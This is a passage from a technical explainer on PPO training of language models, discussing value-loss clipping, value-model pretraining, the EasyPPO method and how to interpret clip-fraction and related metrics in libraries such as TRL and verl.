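Updates on other tokens can still move a prediction out of the range, as happens with the policy ratio, and the tokens that keep their gradient can then push it in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose the value model predicted 0.1 for a prompt, but the policy has improved and now solves it half the time. Updates on earlier minibatches have raised the prediction to 0.35, and the next minibatch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without clipping, the average of R − V is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so the prediction rises towards the correct value of 0.5. With ε_v = 0.2, the right answers have no gradient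 because the prediction has already passed 0.3. The wrong answers still contribute −0.35 each, so the average is −0.175 and the prediction falls.

The delay is short in this example. If the round ends with a prediction of 0.3, the next round's range extends to 0.5, so the value model can then reach the right answer. In the meantime, the low prediction makes the advantages noisier. A prediction of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, with a mean square of 0.25, while a prediction of 0.3 gives +0.7 and −0.3, with a mean square of 0.29. With λ = 1, the low prediction only adds noise, because an error in the prediction for a given text doesn't change the expected policy gradient. With a lower λ, the advantages also depend on later predictions, so the delay also biases the policy's updates.

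### ε_v is in reward units

ε_v limits the difference between two predicted returns, so its effect depends on how large the returns are, unlike the policy's ε, which limits a ratio and so has the same meaning whatever the reward.

| Rewards | ε_v = 0.2 as a share of the range | Batches needed to cross the range at 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20% | 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 10% | 10 |
| −5 to 5 | 2% | 50 |

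An ε_v of 0.2 for rewards between 0 and 1 has the same effect as an ε_v of 2 for rewards between −5 and 5. People don't always adjust ε_v to the range of rewards. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.2 both for a coding task with returns between 0 and 1 and for a mathematics task with returns of −1 and +1, where 0.2 is half as large relative to the range of returns.

Training libraries also differ in their defaults. In their 2025 releases, TRL and torchtune set ε_v to 0.2, and verl sets it to 0.5. When rewards are between 0 and 1, a setting of 0.5 nearly disables clipping. If the old prediction was 0.5, no possible return is more than 0.5 away, so clipping has no effect. If the old prediction was 0.1 and the answer was correct, the prediction can rise to 0.6 on one batch before this token's gradient becomes zero.

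A learned reward model's scores have no fixed range, and the KL penalty often adds another term to the return. An ε_v copied from another project is therefore a poor guide to how strict the clipping will be. Comparing ε_v with the standard deviation of the returns in a few batches is more useful.

### Where the rule came from and the case for it

The 2017 PPO paper trains the value model on the plain squared error. The clipped version comes from OpenAI Baselines, the code that OpenAI released for PPO and other algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues list it first among nine techniques in this code that the PPO paper omits or barely describes. Ziegler and colleagues used the same implementation, PPO2, for their early work on language models, which probably helped bring value-loss clipping into RLHF.

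According to Engstrom and colleagues, the code used the same ε to clip both the policy ratio and the value prediction. This made more sense there than in general, because the code also divided rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of past rewards. With returns on that scale, an ε of 0.2 allows a moderate change in the value prediction.

Without the scaling, a clip range of 0.2 can be extremely strict. Suppose a robot earns 5 points per step and each later step counts 1% less than the one before. The discounted return is then about 500. At 0.2 per batch, the value model would need 2,500 batches to get from 0 to 500.

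Clipping the value loss is meant to prevent sudden changes in the value model's predictions, which would make the advantages used to update the policy unreliable. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and the value model correctly predicts 0.1. One response in the batch is right. If PPO makes many passes over that batch, the value model may learn to predict nearly 1 for similar text. In the next round, an ordinary failure would get an advantage of about −1 instead of −0.1, and PPO would push the policy hard away from text that was no worse than usual. With a clipping range of ε_v = 0.2, the successful response stops raising the prediction once it reaches 0.3, so the failure's advantage is about −0.3.

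A large error can also mean that the value model is wrong. When the policy has just learned to solve a problem, its first successes look the same as lucky ones, so the clip slows learning from both. A lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data would also limit how much a lucky response changes the value model, without treating distant targets differently from near ones.

### Evidence from simulated robots

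Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine techniques in every combination, making 16 versions of PPO: value-loss clipping, reward scaling, network initialization, and a falling learning rate. They trained each version on a simulated humanoid and walker with five random seeds, using the learning rate that worked best for that version. For each technique, they then compared the rewards of the 40 agents that had it with those of the 40 that didn't on each task.

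They conclude that reward scaling, initialization and lowering the learning rate during training each had a significant effect, and that PPO needed them to reach its highest rewards. They don't include value-loss clipping in that conclusion or report a separate figure for it, so it may still have a small effect in either direction.

The design may also hide an effect of value-loss clipping. Half of the agents with value-loss clipping were trained without reward scaling. If ε_v was the same in those runs, the clipping range was far smaller relative to the returns, and the comparison averages over the runs with and without scaling.

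Andrychowicz and colleagues provide stronger evidence, and it goes against value clipping. In one part of their study of PPO's settings, they compared no value clipping with ε_v values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They drew 4,000 random combinations of settings for each of five robot environments, so each option appeared in roughly 800 combinations per environment. The combinations also varied the learning rate, the advantage estimator, the number of parallel simulations and the shape of the value loss. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold, and the team recommends leaving it out.

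The experiments didn't include the usual setting of 0.2, but 0.1 and 1 both did worse than no clipping, so a value between them is unlikely to help.

The same experiment included the Huber loss, another way to limit the influence of distant targets. It equals the squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it, so the gradient for large errors is capped but never zero. It did worse than the squared error in all five environments, again at every threshold. Both ways of limiting large errors hurt performance, so those errors probably contained information needed to train the value model.

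There are several reasons why the harm might be smaller in a language model:

- The standard configuration in these experiments split 2,048 recorded steps into minibatches of 64 and made ten passes, which comes to 320 optimizer steps per batch. The clip had far more opportunities to act than in language-model runs with one to eight steps.
- The robots' value models started from random weights and had a long way to go. In RLHF, the value model often starts as a copy of the reward model.
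- The policy and the value model shared most of their layers in the standard configuration, so a change to the value loss also changed the policy. Language-model training often uses two separate networks.
- The score favors fast learning, so a rule that only delays learning lowers it even if the final policy is just as good.

However, a value model is most likely to memorize lucky returns when it makes many passes over the same batch, so value-loss clipping should have helped most in this setting. The experiments showed no sign of a benefit even there.

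### Evidence from language models

No published experiment on a language model appears to have changed only the value clip. The available evidence comes from training recipes that include value clipping and from experiments that changed other things at the same time.

The most detailed of these is *Secrets of RLHF*, in which Zheng and colleagues assembled PPO-max, a recommended version of PPO, for their 7-billion-parameter dialogue model. PPO-max clips the value loss. It also normalizes and clips the rewards, adds a KL penalty, limits the gradient norm, trains the value model before the policy, and mixes in ordinary language-model training. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps, but PPO-max combines too many techniques for this result to show whether the value clip contributed.

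An appendix to the same paper tests combinations of changes to the rewards, the advantages and the value loss. Zheng and colleagues found that changes to the advantages and to the value function conflicted during training. Training converged when they scaled the rewards and clipped the value loss, and also when they normalized and clipped the rewards and advantages but left the value loss unchanged. They advise against mixing the two approaches.

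This is a useful warning about combinations, but it doesn't test the value clip on its own, because the two successful combinations also treat rewards differently. PPO-max matches neither, since it normalizes and clips the rewards and also clips the value loss.

One of the settings Zheng and colleagues tried limits normalized rewards to between −0.3 and 0.3. Apart from the KL penalty, a return and a sensible prediction can then differ by at most 0.6, and most will differ by much less, so a value clip with an ε_v of 0.2 would have little effect. Reward clipping and value clipping can therefore overlap, and a recipe that uses one may gain nothing from adding the other.

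The runs in which Ahmadian and colleagues removed both clips don't isolate the effect of the value clip either, and with two steps per batch, it would have had little effect anyway. The results suggest only that runs of that kind don't need value clipping.

A direct test would take little compute by the standards of this field. It would need several value-model updates per batch, since the clip has no effect otherwise, and a few seeds for each of perhaps three settings: no clip, a loose ε_v and a tight one. Without such a test, the robot experiments are the only controlled evidence. They give a reason to start with the value clip off, or with ε_v so large that the clip affects only extreme changes.

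### Training the value model before the policy

Recent work on unstable value models has mostly focused on improving their predictions rather than limiting how fast those predictions change. Value pretraining, for example, first holds the policy fixed and trains only the value model on the policy's responses. By the time the policy starts to learn, the value model used to compute its advantages already predicts returns reasonably well.

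Pretraining the value model helps because its usual starting point, a copy of the reward model, has only learned to score finished responses. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Zheng and colleagues compared several ways to start the value model. Copying the reward model and copying the supervised model with a new output layer gave similar final results, but pretraining made the run more stable. They recommend pretraining in place of learning-rate warmup, the common practice of starting with very small updates.

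Value pretraining became more important when people began using PPO for long mathematical reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes VC-PPO, a method that combines value pretraining with separate λ values for the value model and the policy. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer.) The value model uses λ = 1, so it learns directly from the final reward. The policy keeps a λ of 0.95 to reduce noise.

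A single λ of 0.95 works poorly for long responses because the direct influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end. A token 100 places before the end directly receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of that reward, and the rest of its training target comes from the value model's predictions for later tokens. If those predictions are poor, the value model is trained mostly on its own errors. Setting λ to 1 removes this problem.

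*VAPO* adopted both changes. Removing value pretraining lowered its AIME 2024 score from 60 to 11, while removing clip-higher lowered it by 14 points. The first drop is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but its size may not carry over to other setups, because this was one model on one test and the other parts of VAPO may depend on a good value model.

Value-loss clipping with a small ε_v slows value pretraining, which is meant to move the predictions a long way quickly. The slowdown is minor with rewards between 0 and 1, because five batches are enough to cross the whole range. With rewards in the tens, crossing the range could take up much of the pretraining phase, so it would make sense to switch the value clip off until the policy starts to learn.

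### EasyPPO and noisy returns

A value model can still become inaccurate later in the run after value pretraining. Zhou and colleagues found two ways this can happen, even with 512 responses per batch, and developed EasyPPO to address them.

Many recipes leave responses cut off by the length limit out of the policy's update, because the reward for an unfinished answer is unreliable. Leaving them out of the value model's update too causes a problem, because the value model then learns to predict the average return of finished responses instead of the average over all responses.

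Suppose half of the responses to a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the other half are cut off and get 0, so the average over all responses is 0.3. If the value model predicts 0.3, finished responses have an average advantage of +0.3, and training makes finishing more likely. If the value model was trained only on finished responses, it predicts 0.6 and their average advantage is zero. Training can still improve finished responses, but it doesn't make finishing more likely.

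Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a 32,768-token limit. When they excluded unfinished responses from both the policy and value updates, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Including all responses made the reward collapse repeatedly. The best of the three runs excluded unfinished responses from the policy update only, but its reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

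The other problem is that some prompts have much noisier returns than others. For the last layer of the value model, the expected squared length of the gradient on a prompt is proportional to

(V − E[R])² + Var(R)

where E[R] is the prompt's true average return and Var(R) is the variance of its returns. As the value model improves, the prediction error in the first term shrinks, but the variance remains. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt that the policy solves half the time has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time. Even if both predictions are perfect, the first prompt's squared gradient is about five times as large, and all of it is noise.

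EasyPPO makes three changes to PPO:

- It leaves unfinished responses out of the policy's update but keeps them in the value model's update.
- It divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of the returns in that prompt's group of responses.
- It splits each batch into four minibatches for the value model and limits the gradient norm separately in each, so that one extreme response distorts only a quarter of the batch.

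The division needs a minimum standard deviation, because the standard deviation is zero when all responses in a group earn the same reward. For rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of 16, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 0.125. A group with no correct answers therefore gets four times the weight of a group with eight correct answers, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

In theory, weighting whole prompts doesn't change the best prediction for any of them. But EasyPPO computes the weight from the same responses it trains on, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge can introduce a bias. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 44% of that prompt's groups contain no correct answer, and these get about twice the weight of groups with one correct answer. Averaged over many groups, the weighted success rate is roughly 3% instead of 5%, so the value model would predict slightly too low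 a value. For a prompt solved 95% of the time, the prediction would be slightly too high.

Smaller minibatches are also noisier, because each averages over fewer responses. When Zhou and colleagues used four minibatches without the weighting, the policy's performance collapsed and didn't recover. With one minibatch and no weighting, it dropped and then recovered. With the weighting, the policy kept its gains whether they used one minibatch or four. The weighting seems to matter more than the number of minibatches, at least on this task.

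The table gives each method's best score on FrontierCS, a set of programming problems with graded scores; AIME 2024; and Search-R1, where the model answers questions by searching over several turns. In HL-Gauss PPO, the value model predicts a distribution over 101 possible returns instead of a single number.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
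| PPO, unfinished responses left out of the policy's update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO had the best score on all three tasks, and each of the other methods collapsed on at least one. But the differences between best scores are small. EasyPPO leads PPO by 1.5 points on AIME 2024, which is less than half a problem, and the table is based on one run per method and task. The stability results are more interesting, because a best score doesn't reflect what happens later in training.

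Zhou and colleagues repeated the FrontierCS runs with three different starting points for the value model. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs with only the change to unfinished responses did. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if the two methods were equally likely to collapse and two of the six runs did, both would be runs without the full EasyPPO method one time in five.

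VAPO's low scores in this comparison don't contradict the VAPO paper. Every method, including the PPO baseline, first trained only the value model for 30 batches, and the listed λ is 1 for all of them. The PPO baseline therefore already had the two changes that helped VAPO's value model most. The version of VAPO tested here also lacked the method's usual imitation loss.

Accurate value predictions don't prove that a run is healthy. Zhou and colleagues tracked explained variance, which is 1 if the predictions match the returns perfectly and 0 if they do no better than a constant. It rose steadily under EasyPPO and swung sharply under the other methods. But under HL-Gauss PPO on FrontierCS, it came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

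These experiments used value-loss clipping, with ε_v = 0.2, for every method that used the squared error. Clipping could hardly have affected the baselines, which updated the value model once per batch, but it could have affected EasyPPO, which made four updates. The difference between EasyPPO and the baselines may therefore partly reflect value-loss clipping, and EasyPPO was not run without it.

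In the test of the weighting, the version with four minibatches and no weighting collapsed, although the value clip could act in it if it used the same ε_v as the others. The main argument for the clip is that it protects against noisy returns, but that protection wasn't enough there. The predictions may rarely have moved by more than 0.2 in the three updates before the last minibatch, in which case the noise caused the collapse through many small changes that the clip doesn't limit.

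## The clip fraction as a training diagnostic

The clip fraction is the share of tokens affected by clipping in an update. Logging it adds almost no computation, because the program has already calculated every ratio. However, libraries differ in which of two meanings of "affected" they use.

The out-of-range fraction counts every token whose ratio lies outside the clip range:

share of tokens with r < 1 − ε_low or r > 1 + ε_high

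The blocked fraction counts only the tokens whose gradient the clip removes, which are those where the minimum selects the clipped product:

share of tokens with clip(r)·A < r·A

In an example batch of ten tokens with ε = 0.2 on both sides, six tokens have ratios between 0.95 and 1.08, and the other four are as follows.

| Ratio | Advantage | Outside the range | Gradient blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
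| 1.31 | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| 0.74 | Positive | Yes | No |
| 1.26 | Negative | Yes | No |
| 0.71 | Negative | Yes | Yes |

For the same update, one library would log 40% and another 20%. The difference consists of out-of-range tokens whose probabilities moved against their advantages or whose advantages are zero. A large gap can therefore mean that updates on other tokens are pushing many tokens' probabilities against their advantages.

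verl logs the blocked fraction. A user, HuihuiChyan, quoted the code in a GitHub issue titled *[BUG] pg_loss only clipping negative value*, and it counts a token if the clipped loss is larger than the unclipped one. HuihuiChyan asked whether the code should also check the sign of the loss. It doesn't need to, because the comparison already depends on the sign of the advantage. With an advantage of −1, a ratio of 0.71 gives losses of 0.71 and 0.8, so the token counts, while a ratio of 1.26 gives 1.26 and 1.2, so it doesn't.

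The documentation of PyTorch's reinforcement learning library describes its clip fraction as the number of clipped weights (meaning the ratios) divided by the total, which is closer to the out-of-range fraction. Descriptions like this are often too short to show which fraction a library logs, but you can find out by running its loss function on the ten tokens above.

### What to log

The table lists the metric names in two pages of Hugging Face's TRL documentation, *PPO Trainer* and *GRPO Trainer*, and in verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese guide to its settings and metrics.

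| Fraction | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Upper clip | `clip_ratio/high_mean` (GRPO) | Not listed separately |
| Lower clip | `clip_ratio/low_mean` (GRPO) | Not listed separately |
| Both together | `clip_ratio/region_mean` (GRPO), `policy/clipfrac_avg` (PPO) | `actor/pg_clipfrac` |
| Dual clip | Not listed | `actor/pg_clipfrac_lower` |
| Value clip | `val/clipfrac_avg` (PPO) | `critic/vf_clipfrac` |

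In verl, `pg_clipfrac_lower` refers to the dual clip, though the name is easy to misread as the lower clip. The name probably comes from verl's PPO page, which calls the dual-clip constant a "lower bound". verl-omni, a library for training image generators, uses the same name for the share of ratios below 1 − ε. `completions/clipped_ratio` in TRL and `response_length/clip_ratio` in verl are unrelated to the policy clip; both measure the share of responses that reached the length limit.

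Separate upper and lower fractions are useful because the two clips push entropy in opposite directions and have separate settings. If a combined fraction of 2% comes entirely from the lower clip, raising ε_high will change nothing. Dual clipping needs its own metric because the blocked fraction doesn't include the tokens it affects. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 has an unclipped loss of 10 and a clipped loss of 1.2, so `pg_clipfrac` doesn't count it, even though dual clipping has removed its gradient.

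The value clip fraction can also count either all predictions outside the clip range or only those whose gradient is zero because of the clip. These counts differ because a prediction outside the range still has a gradient if it has moved away from the target. With rewards between 0 and 1, verl's default ε_v nearly disables the value clip, so a fraction near zero is normal with that setting.

It also helps to log each fraction by optimizer step within the batch. verl's defaults split a batch of 1,024 prompts into minibatches of 256 and go through them once, which makes four steps. These two invented runs have the same average:

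| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Run A shows ordinary drift as updates accumulate. Run B has a problem that existed before the first update and barely changes with further training on the batch. The two runs look the same on a dashboard that plots only the average.

Libraries also average over tokens in different ways. Another training library, swift, computes the clipped share of each response and then averages those shares. If one response has 10 of its 100 tokens clipped and another has 19 of its 1,900, this average is 5.5%, but only 1.45% of all the tokens are clipped. Clip fractions from two libraries are therefore hard to compare even if both count blocked tokens.

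### When the fraction stays at zero

A clip fraction of zero is normal at the first step on a batch, because every ratio is 1. If the fraction stays at zero on later steps, or there are no later steps, the largest and smallest token ratios at the last step usually show why.

If every ratio is exactly 1, the run is probably taking one optimizer step per batch, which you can confirm by counting the steps. TRL's GRPO trainer does this by default, and the example command in TRL's PPO documentation does it too.

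If the ratios differ only slightly from 1, say between 0.97 and 1.03, the policy is moving too slowly to reach the bounds, and the clip is inactive. It was nearly inactive in the runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, where it affected the loss less than 5% of the time. The learning rate may be too low, but the ratios alone don't prove it. Whether the reward is still rising is a better guide to whether the learning rate needs to change.

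If many token ratios are well outside the clip range but the clip fraction is still zero, the range is probably on the wrong scale. This can happen when someone switches from GRPO to GSPO but keeps ε at 0.2, because GSPO clips an average over the whole response. In TRL, the `clip_ratio` metrics count responses instead of tokens when the ratio is set to the sequence level, so spotting this problem requires logging the per-token ratios separately.

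### When the fraction is above zero on the first step

If some ratios are outside the clipping range before the first update, the program must have computed the current and old probabilities differently or with different weights.

A mismatch in sampling temperature can cause this. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the generation engine samples at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution to about 0.88 and 0.12. If the training software computes its probabilities at a temperature of 1, the rarer token has a ratio of about 1.65 before any training. Twinkle, a library whose GRPO metrics include separate upper and lower clip fractions, takes the sampling temperature as a setting so it can rescale the log-probabilities.

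Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

- Compute the log-probabilities twice with the training software, using the same weights and no update in between. If they differ, the cause is inside the training software, for example dropout. PyTorch's documentation recommends keeping the model in evaluation mode, which switches dropout off, and warns that a mismatch between the two modes can stop a model from learning.
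- If they agree, generate a small batch with the current weights and compare the engine's probabilities with the training software's. A difference here comes from numerical precision, temperature or some other setting.
- If the fresh batch agrees too and only older batches differ, the data are stale. Asynchronous training causes this by design, so a fraction above zero on the first step isn't necessarily an error there.

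verl can log the mean and largest difference between the two sets of probabilities as `training/rollout_probs_diff_mean` and `training/rollout_probs_diff_max`. It does so only if `calculate_log_probs` is on for generation, and the default is off.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the engine's probabilities directly, because precision errors should matter less over a whole response than for a single token. But the clip range is only 0.9997 to 1.0004. If the errors were independent and about 1% per token, more than a quarter of 1,000-token responses would fall outside that range before the first update. Errors on near-certain tokens are probably much smaller, so the proposal may still work. The clip fraction at the first step would be a good test.

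### When the fraction rises

The clip fraction can be expected to rise somewhat from one optimizer step to the next within a batch. If it also rises from one batch to the next, that needs an explanation, and the fractions at each optimizer step help to find it.

If the clip fraction has risen on the first step, the data are getting older or the mismatch between the engine and the training software is growing. Logging how many policy updates old each response is can distinguish these causes. If the first-step fraction is still zero but the second-step fraction has risen, each update is moving the policy further than before, and the natural fix is to lower the learning rate. If the fraction has risen only on the last few steps, the run may be taking too many steps per batch, and cutting those steps may be enough.

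The fraction can also rise because the data have changed. Under GRPO, a token with zero advantage can't be blocked, so the blocked fraction rises when more prompts have both right and wrong answers, even if ratios move no further than before. TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` tracks the share of samples in groups where every response earned the same reward. If that share falls as the blocked fraction rises, that would point to a change in the data.

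### Measured levels and what they say about a "healthy" fraction

A model can train well with a high clip fraction, even though each clipped token is data that the update doesn't use. The clearest example is GSPO, which outperformed GRPO in the 30-billion-parameter comparison while clipping about a hundred times as large a share of tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues add that adjusting the clip ranges did not remove this difference. That can only be true of ranges fairly close to theirs, since GSPO would practically never clip with a range of 0.2.

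The GSPO paper concludes that GRPO's per-token gradients are noisy and make poor use of the data. Yang and colleagues, who developed DCPO, interpret GSPO's high clip fraction as a sign that it wastes informative tokens. Neither paper tests its interpretation separately from the other differences between the algorithms.

The two fractions also measure different things. GSPO clips a whole response when its average ratio crosses a very narrow bound, so the probabilities of most of the tokens it counts may hardly have changed, whereas in GRPO the probability of every clipped token has changed by at least 20% or so. The result shows that learning can be fast when the clip fraction is high, but it doesn't suggest that GRPO would learn faster with more clipping.

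Yang and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same mathematics problems, with 16 optimizer steps per batch, and counted the tokens that clipping excluded from the update. The scores in the table are mean@32, averaged over the same three competitions as in the earlier DCPO results.

| Algorithm | Clip fraction | Score, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Score, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Falls gradually on both models | 41.6 | 31.3 |
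| DAPO | Rises on both models | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| GSPO | Averages over 11% on 7B and over 15% on 14B | 43.3 | 33.5 |
| DCPO | Steady, about a tenth of the GRPO and DAPO levels | 45.2 | 39.0 |

GSPO had the highest clip fraction and DCPO the lowest, and both beat GRPO on both models, so the level of the fraction doesn't predict the ranking. The trend doesn't either, because DAPO's fraction rose throughout training on all four models in the study and DAPO still scored higher than GRPO on each.

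With GRPO, the clip fraction rose on the two smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and fell on the two larger ones. Yang and colleagues don't explain this, but part of the fall may come from the denominator, which includes tokens with zero advantage. During GRPO training, the share of responses with a nonzero advantage dropped from over 90% to under 50%, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it reached about 30%. If clipping always blocked 2% of the tokens with a nonzero advantage, the logged fraction would fall from 1.8% to 0.6% as that share went from 90% to 30%. DAPO replaces prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, so this dilution doesn't affect it. Dilution can't fully explain the GRPO results, because the share of responses with a nonzero advantage also fell on the smaller models, where the clip fraction rose.

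Yang and colleagues also saw large fluctuations and occasional spikes in the clip fractions for GRPO and DAPO, and they suggest that these could destabilize training and lead to entropy collapse. But a spike could equally result from an unstable policy.

### Why a small average can hide a lot of clipping

Most tokens in a response are nearly certain before the policy samples them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yang and colleagues found that about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after roughly 60 training steps, and about 97% after 100 steps. With ε = 0.2, the upper clip can never affect these tokens. The lower clip could block the update for a token whose probability fell from 0.9 to below 0.72, so the paper's description of these tokens as never clipped is slightly too strong, but such a large fall within one batch should be rare.

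Nearly all the clipping must therefore happen among the remaining few percent of tokens, the ones that can still change much. If the overall clip fraction stays at 1% and the clipped tokens all come from this group, the clip affects a fifth of the group at step 60 and a third at step 100. The logged clip fraction would not show this increase.

The clip fraction would be more useful if its denominator included only the tokens that the clip could block. For the upper clip, these are the tokens with a positive advantage and an old probability below 1/(1 + ε_high), which is 0.83 for an ε_high of 0.2 and 0.78 for 0.28. This change takes one extra line of code and also keeps responses with zero advantage from diluting the fraction.

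### What to read alongside it

The clip fraction counts a ratio of 1.21 the same as a ratio of 50, so it can't show how far the clipped tokens' ratios have moved from 1. Several other metrics measure this, although some are less informative than they look.

TRL logs the mean ratio as `val/ratio`. According to its documentation, this should stay around 1.0, and a value such as 2.0 or 0.1 means that updates are too drastic. Such values are a bad sign, but a mean near 1 is only weak evidence that updates are moderate, because the expected ratio is 1 for any new policy as long as the tokens were sampled from the old one. In the ten-token batch, the mean ratio is 1.006, although four of the ten ratios are out of range.

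Approximate KL measures the average movement between the old and current policies. Libraries estimate it from the sampled tokens in more than one way. The verl code that HuihuiChyan quoted averages −log r, which gives 0.011 for the ten-token batch. Another common estimate, often called KL3, averages

r − 1 − log r

and gives 0.017. The two respond very differently to extreme tokens. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 50 raises KL3 by 0.0045, but it lowers the average of −log r by 0.0004. A sudden jump in one token's probability can therefore make the simpler estimate look slightly healthier.

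Approximate KL and the clip fraction are related because both are computed from the same ratios. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that a limit on a token's KL3 is equivalent to an asymmetric clip range. With the formula above, for example, a limit of 0.0177 permits ratios from about 0.82 to 1.2.

Logging the largest ratio reveals extreme tokens that averages hide. Neither TRL's PPO documentation nor verl's list of policy metrics includes it, so users may have to add it themselves. It is especially useful for tokens with negative advantage, because a large ratio there produces a large gradient unless dual clipping removes it.

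Entropy can reveal changes among tokens that the policy didn't sample. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible tokens. The old policy gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0, and the new one 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the old policy sampled the first token, its ratio is 0.96 and the clip has no effect, but entropy has risen from 0.422 to 0.666.

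Their measurements suggest that this matters in practice. Entropy changed most at positions where the sampled token had a probability below 0.2 or above 0.6, but clipping acted mainly on unlikely tokens, so the clip fraction misses much of the entropy change at positions where the sampled token was likely. Their method also removes a token's gradient if the entropy at its position has changed by more than 5%. Adding it to DAPO made entropy and gradient norms steadier and raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4 to 55.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.3 to 66.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The gains are small, but the steadier training supports monitoring entropy as well as the ratios.

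The gradient norm measures the size of the whole batch's gradient, including the contribution from a few tokens with huge ratios. verl's guide describes its `actor/grad_norm` as the norm after gradient clipping, with a default threshold of 1.0. If that is accurate, the logged value can't exceed 1.0 by default, and a spike appears only as a reading of 1.0. A higher reading would mean the code logs the norm before clipping, which is more useful for diagnosis.

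### Rules of thumb instead of a threshold

People who use the clip fraction mostly rely on rules of thumb. TRL's documentation gives a target for the mean ratio but not for the clip fraction. verl's guide recommends a clip range between 0.1 and 0.3 but doesn't give a normal clip fraction for that range. Verma's list of first checks for a failing run includes the largest ratio, entropy and response length, but not the clip fraction.

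The available measurements also make a universal threshold unlikely. Models trained with GSPO learned well with average clip fractions above 11%, while Qi and colleagues traced a collapse to harmful updates that never exceeded about 0.5% of the total. A 5% threshold would have flagged the successful runs and might have missed the collapse.

A rising clip fraction is only a slightly better warning. The fraction rose alongside the instability in *INTELLECT-2*, but it also rose for DAPO in experiments by Yang and colleagues, without a comparable failure. In a tutorial by walkinglabs, the logged fraction varied between 0% and 10.6% even though the PPO agent reached a perfect average score on a small control task.

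Until someone tests a clip-fraction threshold on many runs with known outcomes, the best reference is an earlier successful run with the same algorithm, clip range, number of steps per batch and formula for the clip fraction. If the clip fraction departs from that run's usual level, it is worth checking the largest ratio, the entropy and the gradient norm before changing ε.
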